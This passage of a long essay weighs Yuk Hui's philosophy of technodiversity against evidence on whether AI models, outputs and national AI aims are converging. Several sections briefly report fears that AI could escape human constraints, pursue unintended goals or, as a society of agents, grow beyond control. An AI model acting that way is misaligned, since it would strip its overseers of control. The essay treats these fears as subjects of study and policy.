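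One of Hui's examples is Pao Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. When Duke Wen Huei asks about his work, Pao Ding explains that he at first saw the whole animal, after three years saw it in parts, and now works without looking, guiding the blade into the gaps between bones and tendons. A good butcher needs a new knife every year because he cuts through tendons, and a bad butcher every month because he cuts through bone. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it looks freshly sharpened. The duke replies that this explanation has taught him how to live.

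Hui reads the story of the butcher Pao Ding through the Chinese terms *dao*, the way or principle that lies beyond any particular form, and *qi*, a tool or vessel. Pao Ding became a master by understanding the dao of the animal, not by buying a better knife or practising his strokes, so his skill is also a way of living well. His knife "fully realizes itself as a knife" by passing only through empty spaces.

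The butcher story in the *Zhuangzi* shows that people can attach a moral outlook to a technique, but it less clearly shows a different technology. The knife is ordinary, and a Greek butcher would have found the joints in the same places. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates uses the same image as a rule for sorting concepts, advising thinkers to divide things at their natural joints and not hack at them like a bad butcher. The *Zhuangzi* uses it to teach a lesson in living. The comparison supports Hui's claim that cultures fit the same activity into different pictures of the world, but a different technological future would also require those pictures to lead to different tools. Hui warns that the story is only an example from antiquity and that his explanation of it is not a programme.

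Hui calls the existence of many cosmotechnics technodiversity, and argues that biodiversity and the diversity of thought both depend on it. If farmers everywhere use the same machines and seed, for example, their fields and their knowledge of farming become similar. Hui therefore opposes visions of convergence such as the single "super brain" that the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected to envelop the planet.

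### Acceleration as a change of direction

Hui's case for redirecting technology makes use of school physics. Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time it takes:

a = (v₂ − v₁)/t

Hui argues that people could accelerate technology by changing its direction, without pushing its speed to the extreme. Velocity has a direction as well as a size, so a change in either is acceleration. If a car heading north at 20 metres per second follows a bend and is heading east at the same speed ten seconds later, it has accelerated at an average of about 2.8 metres per second squared.

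This separates him from both accelerationists and advocates of slowing down. Accelerationists want technology to go faster, and those on the left hope capitalism will then break down under its own contradictions. Hui doubts this will happen, and recalls that the French socialist Henri de Saint-Simon expected better transport to bring socialism by spreading goods more evenly. But a good rail network can also reinforce inequality, because it distributes capitalist resources more efficiently. Hui also wants to avoid slowing down, which the sociologist Hartmut Rosa proposes.

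The distinction points to a gap in Kurzweil's evidence. His curve plots only computing power per dollar, so it would look the same if people used that power for something completely different. It therefore cannot show that technology has only one direction.

But the car turns because there is a road to the east and someone is driving it. The comparison shows that the word "acceleration" allows for a change of direction, but it leaves open whether technology has another direction to take and who could steer it there.

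### Neoreactionaries and the escape from politics

Among those who want a single technological future, Hui pays most attention to the neoreactionaries, a loose group of writers who reject democracy and equality. He names the British philosopher Nick Land; the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and sees the state as a business; and the investor Peter Thiel, who backed Yarvin's company.

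Hui diagnoses the neoreactionaries with what Hegel called an unhappy consciousness, which is aware of a contradiction but can't overcome it. The West spread its technology and markets across the world and expected to stay ahead. Now that other countries have caught up, the neoreactionaries blame the Enlightenment's commitment to democracy and equality, but Hui thinks they are anxious about losing a privilege. They see technology as a way out. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and looked to cyberspace, outer space and the oceans for an escape from politics. He has also described strong AI as "like a cosmic lottery ticket", which will bring either utopia or the end of humanity. Land admires Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore as places that gave up politics for productivity. Hui considers this view a detached observer's projection.

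According to Hui, these writers are speculating about a superintelligence that "will save human beings from politics". He calls for a strategy against "the relentless depoliticization and proletarianization driven by the transhumanist fantasy of superintelligence". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Hui doesn't define depoliticisation or proletarianisation, but he probably uses the second term as his teacher Bernard Stiegler did, to mean the loss of people's knowledge and skill to machines. Later in 2017, and again in 2019, Hui made a different complaint, that people present one technological future as "the only option". Someone could accept that only one future is possible, and might bitterly resent that future, without longing to escape from politics.

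The neoreactionaries matter more than they did when Hui first wrote about them. In February 2025 he argued that they had gained entry to the White House through Vice President J. D. Vance, whom he describes as closely tied to Yarvin and Thiel. Their influence is a good reason to study what they want, but they don't represent everyone who expects superintelligence. On the discussion page for Hui's e-flux essay *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, a reader correctly objected that a footnote wrongly counts Eliezer Yudkowsky among the movement's main thinkers. Yudkowsky fears an intelligence explosion, as Good did in his last years, and neither man saw it as a way to get rid of democracy.

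In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, a 2020 interview with Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, Hui likewise grouped Thiel with Kurzweil as advocates of one global system. Kurzweil, however, promises abundance for everyone and counts the spread of democracy as progress.

### Whether physics leaves room for other technologies

Hui accepts that technology has a universal dimension and that a transistor, for example, works the same way in Shenzhen and in Texas. He denies only that this dimension determines everything else. Physics determines whether a design will work, but many designs work, and people have to choose which to pursue.

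The surviving alternative that Hui described to Gardels is traditional Chinese medicine, which aims to foster harmony within the body, whereas he describes Western medicine as treating the body mechanistically. In the 1970s, the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou was looking for a malaria drug and found advice in a fourth-century medical handbook to soak sweet wormwood in water and wring out the juice. This made her suspect that heat was destroying the active ingredient, so she extracted it at a low temperature and obtained artemisinin, on which the standard treatments for malaria now depend. An older tradition led her to search where few others were looking, but chemistry and clinical trials had to establish whether the drug worked, and it is now part of the same pharmacology as every other drug.

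Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher whose work helped inspire the concept of cosmotechnics, raises a more general difficulty. He held that technology has a rationality that crosses cultural boundaries. One of his examples was the air-cooled engine. In early engines the fins on the cylinder head only shed heat, but in later ones they also stiffen the metal, so engineers can make the wall thinner. People can recognise this as an improvement whatever their cosmology. Simondon concluded that groups who revolt against technology in the name of their culture have misunderstood technology, and he hoped that better technology would help end the conflict between the two.

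Hui replies that in the colonial period differences in technology also maintained differences in power. This is true, but it doesn't answer Simondon. A way of building engines can be valid for everybody and still help whoever learns it first to dominate the rest. Hui's distinction between dimensions is a better answer. The improved fins cool an engine better, but they don't determine whether a town should fill its streets with motorcycles. Simondon's argument is a reason to reject a separate Chinese physics or engine, but Hui doesn't defend either. He defends a plurality of purposes, which the argument leaves open.

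The claim that technology can serve different purposes is much weaker than the word "cosmotechnics" suggests, however, and rivalry between societies may undermine even that claim. Languages can coexist for centuries because none is better at displacing the others, but an army with rifles beats an army with bows regardless of either side's cosmology. Past technologies may have been so diverse mainly because societies lived far apart. If so, past diversity is poor evidence for future diversity, and Hui needs a further argument to connect them.

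In 2019 Hui conceded that China or Russia would lose its competitive edge if it slowed down, and asked who could escape the competition to master AI. He answered that "true philosophical thinking" is the only possible response, but this would not reassure a government that feared its neighbour. Vinge argued that bans only hand the advance to a rival, and the same objection applies to a country that redirects its AI research towards harmony with nature while others pursue power. Such a country would need either an equally powerful alternative or an agreement that its rivals would keep. In 2020 Hui proposed an "epistemological diplomacy", which he expected intellectuals to start sooner than diplomats, but he did not say what the parties would agree to or how anyone would enforce it.

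### Whose cosmology, and whose state

Hui often writes as if a civilisation had one way of thinking. He told Gardels that Chinese thought is "fundamentally relational" while Western thought is about substance, though he admitted that he risked oversimplifying and that any generalisation on this scale has exceptions. One exception is Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, who asked why people should revere heaven and sing its praises when they could regulate it and put it to use. His attitude is close to the one Hui attributes to modern Europe. By Hui's own account, China's modernisers have also embraced the Western meaning of technology for 150 years, which is long enough for it to count as part of Chinese thought.

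Hui is more careful in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, where he describes the relation between dao and qi as something that Chinese thinkers reworked in successive crises, from the decline of the Zhou dynasty to the spread of Buddhism and modernisation. This view of the tradition as a long argument with many sides is easier to defend, but it does not point to one Chinese technology.

*Technology After Hegemony*, the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of Hui's *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021), finds that his phrasing sometimes falls back on a fixed idea of identity. The reviewer quotes his statement that each culture has its own cosmology, a product of its geography and "the imagination of its people".

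Nationalists can easily turn the idea that each people has its own technology into a slogan. In *After Europe, Before the World*, Alex Taek-Gwang Lee recalls the Kyoto School, a group of Japanese philosophers whose critique of Western modernity became entangled with imperial ideology by the 1940s. He credits Hui with seeing the danger and refusing to name Asia as Europe's successor. Lee adds that anyone who speaks of East, West and tradition is already using civilisational categories, and that Hui doesn't always show how to avoid being drawn back into them.

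Hui has repeatedly tried to rule out this reading. He writes that "planetary thinking is not nationalist thinking", and he distances himself from traditionalists such as the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin. He has criticised a movement in Hong Kong for combining local culture with racism against mainland Chinese. In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, he also rejects attempts to discover national or regional "alternative modernities". He wants people to treat tradition as a way of knowing that they can transform, not as an essence they inherit. In 2025 he asked how anyone could be sure that such pluralism was not "a disguised monism", and noted that Dugin had taken up the pluralism of the Nazi legal theorist Carl Schmitt for his own Eurasian bloc. But Hui does not say who would decide what counts as a local technology. In practice the state would often decide, because it has the budget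 and the police.

Hui turned to the state in *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), the last volume of a trilogy that also includes *Art and Cosmotechnics*. According to a review by Eckersall (2025), Hui calls the book a first attempt at a "Tractatus Politico-Technologicus", because he thinks political philosophy and the philosophy of technology are now inseparable. The book develops what he calls a political epistemology. In his 2025 essay, he uses the term for ideas that people carry over from science into politics. His example is the belief that societies, like the open systems of thermodynamics, must stay open to economic activity and that political rights will follow. He thinks this belief collapsed once globalisation stopped favouring the United States. The book ends by presenting technodiversity, together with the diversity of life and thought, as a starting point for politics on a planetary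 scale. *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, a review for the journal Theory, Culture & Society, argues that problems of sovereignty persist in this approach because nation-states have an "iron-grip" on politics.

### What another cosmotechnics would build

Gardels asked Hui what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, and suggested that so far its main products seemed to be the surveillance state and babies born from gene-edited embryos. Hui answered that a better algorithm for China's social credit system or better 5G would only contribute to "the mono-technological culture of the present". He wanted to know whether Chinese thought could produce "an entirely new framework" for what the West calls scientific progress. He acknowledged that some people joke about "Daoist robots", and took the joke as a reason to think about how non-European thought could change technology's course.

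This reply is consistent with his view that China and the West are on the same time-axis, and it means he doesn't have to defend surveillance. But it makes his view hard to test. If every powerful technology that China builds counts as Western technology in Chinese hands, nothing China is likely to build soon could show whether a Chinese cosmotechnics exists. Hui gives no criterion for recognising one. He wrote in 2020 that people had yet to discuss how to develop new design practices, in fields from agriculture to industrial production, that would transform industry instead of serving it.

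Hui's 2023 essay on ChatGPT is more practical. He proposes that people stop picturing machines as imitation humans and develop a "culture of prosthesis", in which technology helps its users to realise their potential instead of competing with them. He also thinks that the AI industry's predictions about which jobs will disappear have become self-fulfilling, because companies then work to replace people. A designer could act on his proposal now, for instance by building a tool that teaches nurses to read scans instead of a system that reads the scans for them. This is the most usable part of Hui's programme, but it owes little to the non-European cosmologies that make the programme distinctive.

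*Kant Machine* (2026) also addresses the idea of a single future, by asking what machines cannot settle for people. Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, sets out its three questions: what counts as an intelligent machine, whether a machine can be moral, and whether there is an algorithm for perpetual peace. Hui answers that morality requires a being to give itself laws, which is more than talking fluently about morality, and that no algorithm can arbitrate between conflicting universal claims. On this view, a superintelligence could not calculate the right political order for the whole planet.

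In July Hui applied the same reasoning to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), a summary of his interview with the Dutch magazine Filosofie Magazine, he thinks that asking how to make AI follow human norms is the wrong question. Norms differ between cultures and even within a country, and a machine always follows rules that someone else has imposed on it. He argues that people cannot outsource judgement to weapons or chatbots.

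The remark about differences within a country is welcome because it concedes much of what his critics say about treating cultures as single units. The claim about rules is less helpful, because a machine that lacks moral autonomy in Kant's sense can still act against the wishes of the people who trained it and be just as dangerous. Good's worry about whether the machine would be "docile enough" concerned its behaviour.

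Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, finds the chapter on peace the more persuasive part of the book because it presents peace as something people must keep rebuilding through conflict, negotiation and law. But he points out that Hui's "peace machine" is only a philosophical diagram, and that Hui does not explain what it would compute or when it would stop. Roome objects that the book places moral reasoning almost entirely inside one rational mind, whereas people form their judgement with others. Hui had partly answered this objection in an essay that spring. According to the summary in e-flux's *Issue 161* (2026), he described the university as a place where people contest knowledge and reason through shared learning and debate, and argued that rule by AI is limited because the university cannot be fully automated.

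Hui now has money to develop the missing part of his argument. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Professor Yuk Hui Awarded NWO Vici Grant* announces 1.5 million euros from the Dutch Research Council for a new philosophical and political framework for AI, based on technodiversity. Describing one machine that such a framework would favour, and that engineers would not otherwise build, would answer several of his critics.

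## Whether AI development is in fact converging

Hui's remark that East and West are developing "the same plan, the same technology" combines three claims: that developers build AI systems in the same way, that the systems produce the same outputs, and that the developers have the same goal. Each can be true without the others. The same neural-network design can translate Hindi or propose drug molecules, depending on its training data. Mechanical and electronic calculators give the same sums by unrelated means. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to put people on the Moon, but they built very different rockets.

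Hui defines technodiversity by purpose and underlying thought, so the claim that AI development is converging in purpose matters most to his argument. Convergence in purpose is also the hardest kind to measure, and most of the data concern how AI systems are built and what they produce.

### How laboratories build their models

The leading models of 2026 whose designs are public are built in similar ways. Nearly all are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. Most of the large ones are also mixtures of experts, which save computing by sending each piece of text through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 40 billion at a time, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026).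 Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee, is also a mixture of experts, with 400 billion parameters. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten designs from early 2026, by American, Chinese and Canadian developers, and explains them using a shared set of components. One of these components, a way of saving memory on long texts, came from China's DeepSeek in 2024.

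The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the designs of their strongest models secret, and developers who release a model's weights (its learned parameters) rarely reveal how they trained it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla found no full data recipe for any of the 16 notable open releases it counted.

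AI developers use different hardware. Brasil 247's *Precisamos de um novo Tratado de Nerchinsk para a governança da IA?* reports that DeepSeek V4 was the company's first model to work fully with Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes China less dependent on American suppliers. But Huawei's chips do the same job as the ones used before.

Chinese companies are also more willing to give their models away. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models are Chinese. This looks more like business strategy than national philosophy, because companies keep changing their policies. Meta has gone from open to closed, OpenAI has released an open model again, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest one.

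Copying may explain some of the similarity. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions complaints that Chinese laboratories practise distillation, or training a model on the answers of another developer's model.

Analysts often express the gap between models in months, which is a literal version of Hui's global time-axis. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a closed model had first reached the same score. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when released, and most others were two to six months behind. But Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind, so the lag separates open models from closed ones at least as much as China from America. The method would also give every model a date regardless of what its makers were trying to do, so, like Kurzweil's curve, it can't show that there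 is only one line of development.

### Whether models represent the world alike

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which researchers treat as a position in space. Two networks represent the world similarly if they place the same items close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more alike, though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. They proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms.

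Later work has narrowed this claim. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much similarity would appear by chance. One can estimate this by shuffling the items, so that a picture of a cat in one model is paired with a sentence about a bridge in the other, and then count only the similarity above the shuffled score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that in this test the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but remained on measures that compare only each item's nearest neighbours. For instance, two large models might both place Paris and Marseille nearest to Lyon, but at different distances.

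That correction may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the way it handles a model's layers can make the trend disappear, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains an open question. Opinions on the overall evidence differ widely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation.

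Large models seem to be growing more alike in which things they represent as similar. If any good learner would find the same structure in the world, this convergence belongs to the universal dimension of technology, which Hui accepts. If it arises because developers collected much the same text from the internet, it is a historical accident that other developers could avoid. Training one set of models only on Chinese writing and another only on English, then comparing them, could help to distinguish these explanations. Even complete convergence would not settle which purposes to pursue, since people who agree about which things are similar can still disagree about what to do with them.

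### What the models write

The best-known evidence on whether models' outputs are converging comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested more than 70 models and report on 25 in detail. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots, such as a request for a motto. Software scored how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 as the maximum. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

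A model's country of origin made little difference in the examples Jiang and colleagues give. DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity score of 0.82 with a model from Alibaba and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues don't know why, but suggest developers may share data sources or have trained on text from other models.

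Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different requests are the wrong baseline. Two answers to one request share a subject, a language and a rough length, so they will score as similar even if their ideas are unrelated. Using the original team's data, they paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median score was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The 0.71 at the bottom of the range for different models is therefore about what two answers with different ideas would score. But answers to the same request in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some of the convergence is real.

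Neither team knows how varied people's own answers would be. Of 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 American models, 80.5% included a river. This may reflect an old human habit rather than a hive mind, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect human answers but set it aside because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

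Rewording the request also made the answers more varied by several numerical measures. The strongest version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, though, so the gain may be mostly in wording.

The similarity between language models' outputs would matter more if using the models also made people write alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and asked them to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and the fourth was a request to a boss for leave. GPT-4o offered suggestions to 65 of the participants as they typed, and the rest wrote unaided.

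With GPT-4o's suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, where always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%. The Indian texts moved towards unaided American writing more than the American texts moved towards unaided Indian writing. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Indians who described Diwali unaided often included religious details such as the worship of the goddess Laxmi. Those who used the suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

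The study is small, and its similarity tests treat several thousand pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than they appear from the statistics. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, the study is the closest thing to direct evidence for Hui's worry, because it shows that using a tool made people from one culture write more like people from another. But Agarwal and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o gave Indian suggestions once the text contained Indian context. Its Western bias was a default that a company could probably have reduced by telling the model where the writer lived.

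### What the makers want

China's government mostly presents AI as a way to improve the economy. Its "AI Plus" policy, issued by the State Council in August 2025, calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumption and public services. It aims for more than 70% uptake of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, and meeting them doesn't require superintelligence.

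The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees general intelligence as both attainable and necessary. The Wire China likewise calls it a misconception that Beijing isn't interested in AGI, a conclusion many Western observers had reached. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 gives these arguments some support. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan lists exploring pathways to AGI separately from general-purpose large models. But the plan's executive summary omits AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not committed to it.

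Leaders of Chinese companies disagree about the aim of AI development. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says that China should use AI to solve practical problems of development and leaves the philosophical questions to America. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This fits most of the statements, but not Wu's.

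Many Chinese researchers also expect to reach AGI by a different route. American laboratories are counting on AI that writes code and does AI research. Qian finds that Chinese scientists more often describe a loop in which a model acts in the physical world through a robot and learns from the result. This loop would be slower, because robots can't run experiments as quickly as software can. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, and several members of China's scientific elite have described versions of it.

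This is a real difference in method, and it could lead to a different AI industry. But it probably comes more from resources than from cosmology. China is short of advanced chips and strong in manufacturing, so its researchers have good reason to favour a theory in which robots matter more than computing power. American researchers have the chips and favour a theory centred on software. Both groups aim for human-level intelligence that keeps improving itself.

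Companies' announcements are also a poor guide to what they do. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A system at the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Neither organisation called this recursive self-improvement. A laboratory trying to build a better coding assistant will do much the same work for several years as one trying to build a superintelligence.

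In September President Trump ordered American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Jiang Yuhao, a Chinese scholar, criticised the change. He said a new name would not solve the real problem, that AI has done little for productivity outside the technology industry.

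### The *Qiushi* essay

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the byline 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

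jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. It remains one passage in a long essay about governance, which does not ask anyone to slow down. Some readers take the Chinese phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and some take the essay as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. At the least, the fear that I. J. Good described in 1965 is now respectable in Beijing. A shared fear is not a shared goal, however, and a government can worry about an intelligence explosion without wanting one.

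The *Qiushi* essay takes two positions on whether there is a single future. The first resembles Hui's and favours many kinds of regulation. The essay argues that countries should choose rules that suit their own conditions and that nobody should impose a single regulatory template. It criticises some states, without naming them, for exporting a single standard of values. It also contrasts a Western approach that starts from individual rights with the view of developing countries, which balance the individual against the public interest.

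The essay describes no such variety in the technology itself. It says most developing countries have been left outside the process of AI development, and calls for others to help them catch up by providing computing power and training. It compares AI to a fine horse that humanity must learn to ride, and presents a choice between suffering the impact passively and going along with the wave of technological revolution, without considering a different kind of AI. Hui considers this attitude naive in East Asia's nineteenth-century modernisers.

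### A society of agents

The most direct attack on the idea of a single endpoint comes from James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a research team at Google. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the traditional picture of the singularity, in which one enormous mind improves itself to godlike power, is almost certainly wrong. They think intelligence has always been social. In their account, earlier intelligence explosions came when primates formed larger groups, when language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and when writing and bureaucracy produced systems that no participant fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

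They expect AI to continue in the same way, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents that divide up tasks, copy themselves, argue and recombine. As evidence, they first cite their earlier experiment, which found that a single reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, produces something like a debate between several points of view as it works on a problem, and that strengthening this debate made the answers more accurate. The models developed this behaviour in training that rewarded only correct answers.

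Evans and his co-authors propose making AI safe through institutions, instead of the usual method of correcting one model at a time. They argue that courts work because "judge" and "jury" are defined roles, whoever fills them, and that AI agents could have defined roles too. An AI in a labour department might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and one in the judiciary might check the executive branch's software. Evans and his co-authors worry that belief in a "monolithic singularity" leads governments to guard against a technology that may never exist.

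The way laboratories use AI already looks more like many agents than one mind, but the danger remains. Good's argument depends on machines designing better machines, and ten thousand agents dividing that work would meet this condition as well as one. A society of agents could also grow beyond human control without any of its members intending it.

Checks between agents also work only if the agents make different mistakes. If a company's hiring model and the government's auditing model learned from much the same text, they may overlook the same kind of discrimination. Jiang and colleagues warn of this problem when several models are combined to get variety. Some existing agent societies are also less autonomous than they seem. Evans and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of the future, but *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that within days of the first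 excitement about the site, reporters found that people could control accounts and pose as agents.

By Hui's definition, a society of agents offers mostly variety within one technology rather than technodiversity. The agents could run on a handful of models from a handful of companies and still hold a trillion conversations. They would differ in role and opinion, as the staff of a large bank do, while serving the purposes of whoever deployed them. Evans and his co-authors replace the single mind with many agents, but they still place AI at the end of a single history that runs from primates through language and writing, and their model institutions are courts, markets and the American founders' separation of powers. Some of the societies they propose might still come to qualify as technodiversity if a community could write its own roles and rules for its agents and decide what they were for.

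### Results that would count for or against Hui

The claim that AI development is homogeneous today is separate from the claim that it could be different. If developers with openly different purposes kept arriving at the same product, that would be evidence of homogeneity. For example, if a ministry wanted AI to help care for the elderly and a company wanted superintelligence, but both trained the same kind of model on the same data and judged it by the same tests, Hui would be right about the present. He would be wrong if developers trained their systems for such different purposes that it made no sense to rank them by how many months ahead or behind they were.

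To show that other technologies are possible, Hui needs at least one system that was designed for a different purpose and that people keep using when they could switch. The American start-up Noeri may offer a test. Clark reports in his newsletter that it has raised $110 million to build many small intelligences, "each tuned to a place, a people or a problem". Chatbots with local knowledge would only be a range of products, but the project would be closer to technodiversity if the people each system was built for decided what it should learn and when it should not intervene.

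The cause of any convergence matters as much as its extent. Similarity that comes from distillation, shared web text and competition between states is contingent, so Hui's alternative remains possible in principle. If models trained on entirely separate texts still developed the same representations and habits, that would be evidence against his view, because the similarity would seem to come from the world or the task.

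A useful and inexpensive experiment would be to repeat the writing study with suggestions from one of the two models that the Indian company Sarvam released in March 2026. If Indian writers kept their own style, an ordinary model with different training would have been enough to protect it, and Hui would have to explain what a separate technology would add. If their writing still drifted towards American English, the cause would be something more fundamental than the developer's nationality.

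## Whether technology follows a course of its own

Developers with different aims may still build much the same AI if technology severely limits their choices. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. *Technological Determinism*, a page on Middlebury College's wiki, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that technology follows a predictable path which culture and politics cannot influence, and the second is that it then organises society in ways that help it develop further. People can accept either claim without the other, and the most defensible kind of determinism does not depend on either.

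### Inner logic, social effects and competition

People who believe technology has an inner logic think that each invention makes a few others possible and nearly obvious, so that inventions arrive in a more or less fixed order no matter who makes them. Their best evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. But telegraph companies wanted to send several messages down one wire, and Bell and Gray both came to the telephone while working on that problem. Their same-day filings show that the necessary knowledge was available, but also that both inventors were hoping to sell to the same customers.

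Other determinists hold that technology determines the shape of society. In 1853, Karl Marx expected railways to dissolve the Indian caste system, because modern industry would break up the hereditary division of labour on which caste rested. India built one of the largest railway networks in the world, and caste survived. The railways changed India a great deal, but their effects also depended on who owned them, who could afford to travel and what people already believed.

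A more modest determinism rests on competition. If a new weapon or machine gives a decisive advantage, rivals who cannot trust one another have to adopt it or lose, even if all of them would prefer that it didn't exist. This argument doesn't assume that inventions follow a fixed order.

Forecasters of a singularity rely on different versions of the idea that technology follows its own course. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim about technology's inner logic. Vinge argues from competition when he remarks that a ban only hands the advance to a rival, and Good's pessimism in old age was also about competition. Refuting Kurzweil's law would therefore not refute Vinge's argument.

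### From Ellul's warning to a promise

In *The Technological Society* (1954; English translation 1964), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the fullest version of the idea that technology has an inner logic. He used "technique" to mean any rational method of getting the most efficient result, including office routines and propaganda as well as machines. *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics* (Vaccari, 2020) lists the five features that Ellul found in the technical system: automatism, self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy.

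For Ellul, automatism means that once people can measure which method works best, the choice is no longer really theirs. Self-augmentation means that many small improvements build on one another, so the system grows without anyone directing it. Monism means that techniques form a single whole, so people cannot keep the good ones and drop the bad. His example was policing, since a force that wants to be certain of catching criminals has to watch everybody. Universalism is the spread of technique to every country and every part of life, and autonomy is its independence from morality, politics and economics.

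Philosophers call this view substantivism because it treats technology as a thing in its own right rather than a set of tools. Ellul meant it as a warning. He expected technique to crush even capitalism, and he approved of *The Communist Manifesto*'s comparison of modern society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up. But in his foreword to the American edition, he reminded readers that events would go as he described only if people failed to pull themselves together and assert themselves.

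Vaccari argues that singularity writers have turned the warning into a promise, and calls their version neosubstantivism. Ellul contrasted technique with nature, but these writers treat technology as part of nature. Kurzweil treats exponential growth as a feature of every evolutionary process, with technology as a leading example. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, calls the world's machines and systems collectively "the technium", and describes it in *What Technology Wants* as a seventh kingdom of nature. Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president for the Transhumanist Party, called merging with machines "the obvious destiny of our species". Vaccari compares such claims to the way economists since the eighteenth century have described markets as natural, self-regulating systems that politicians should leave alone.

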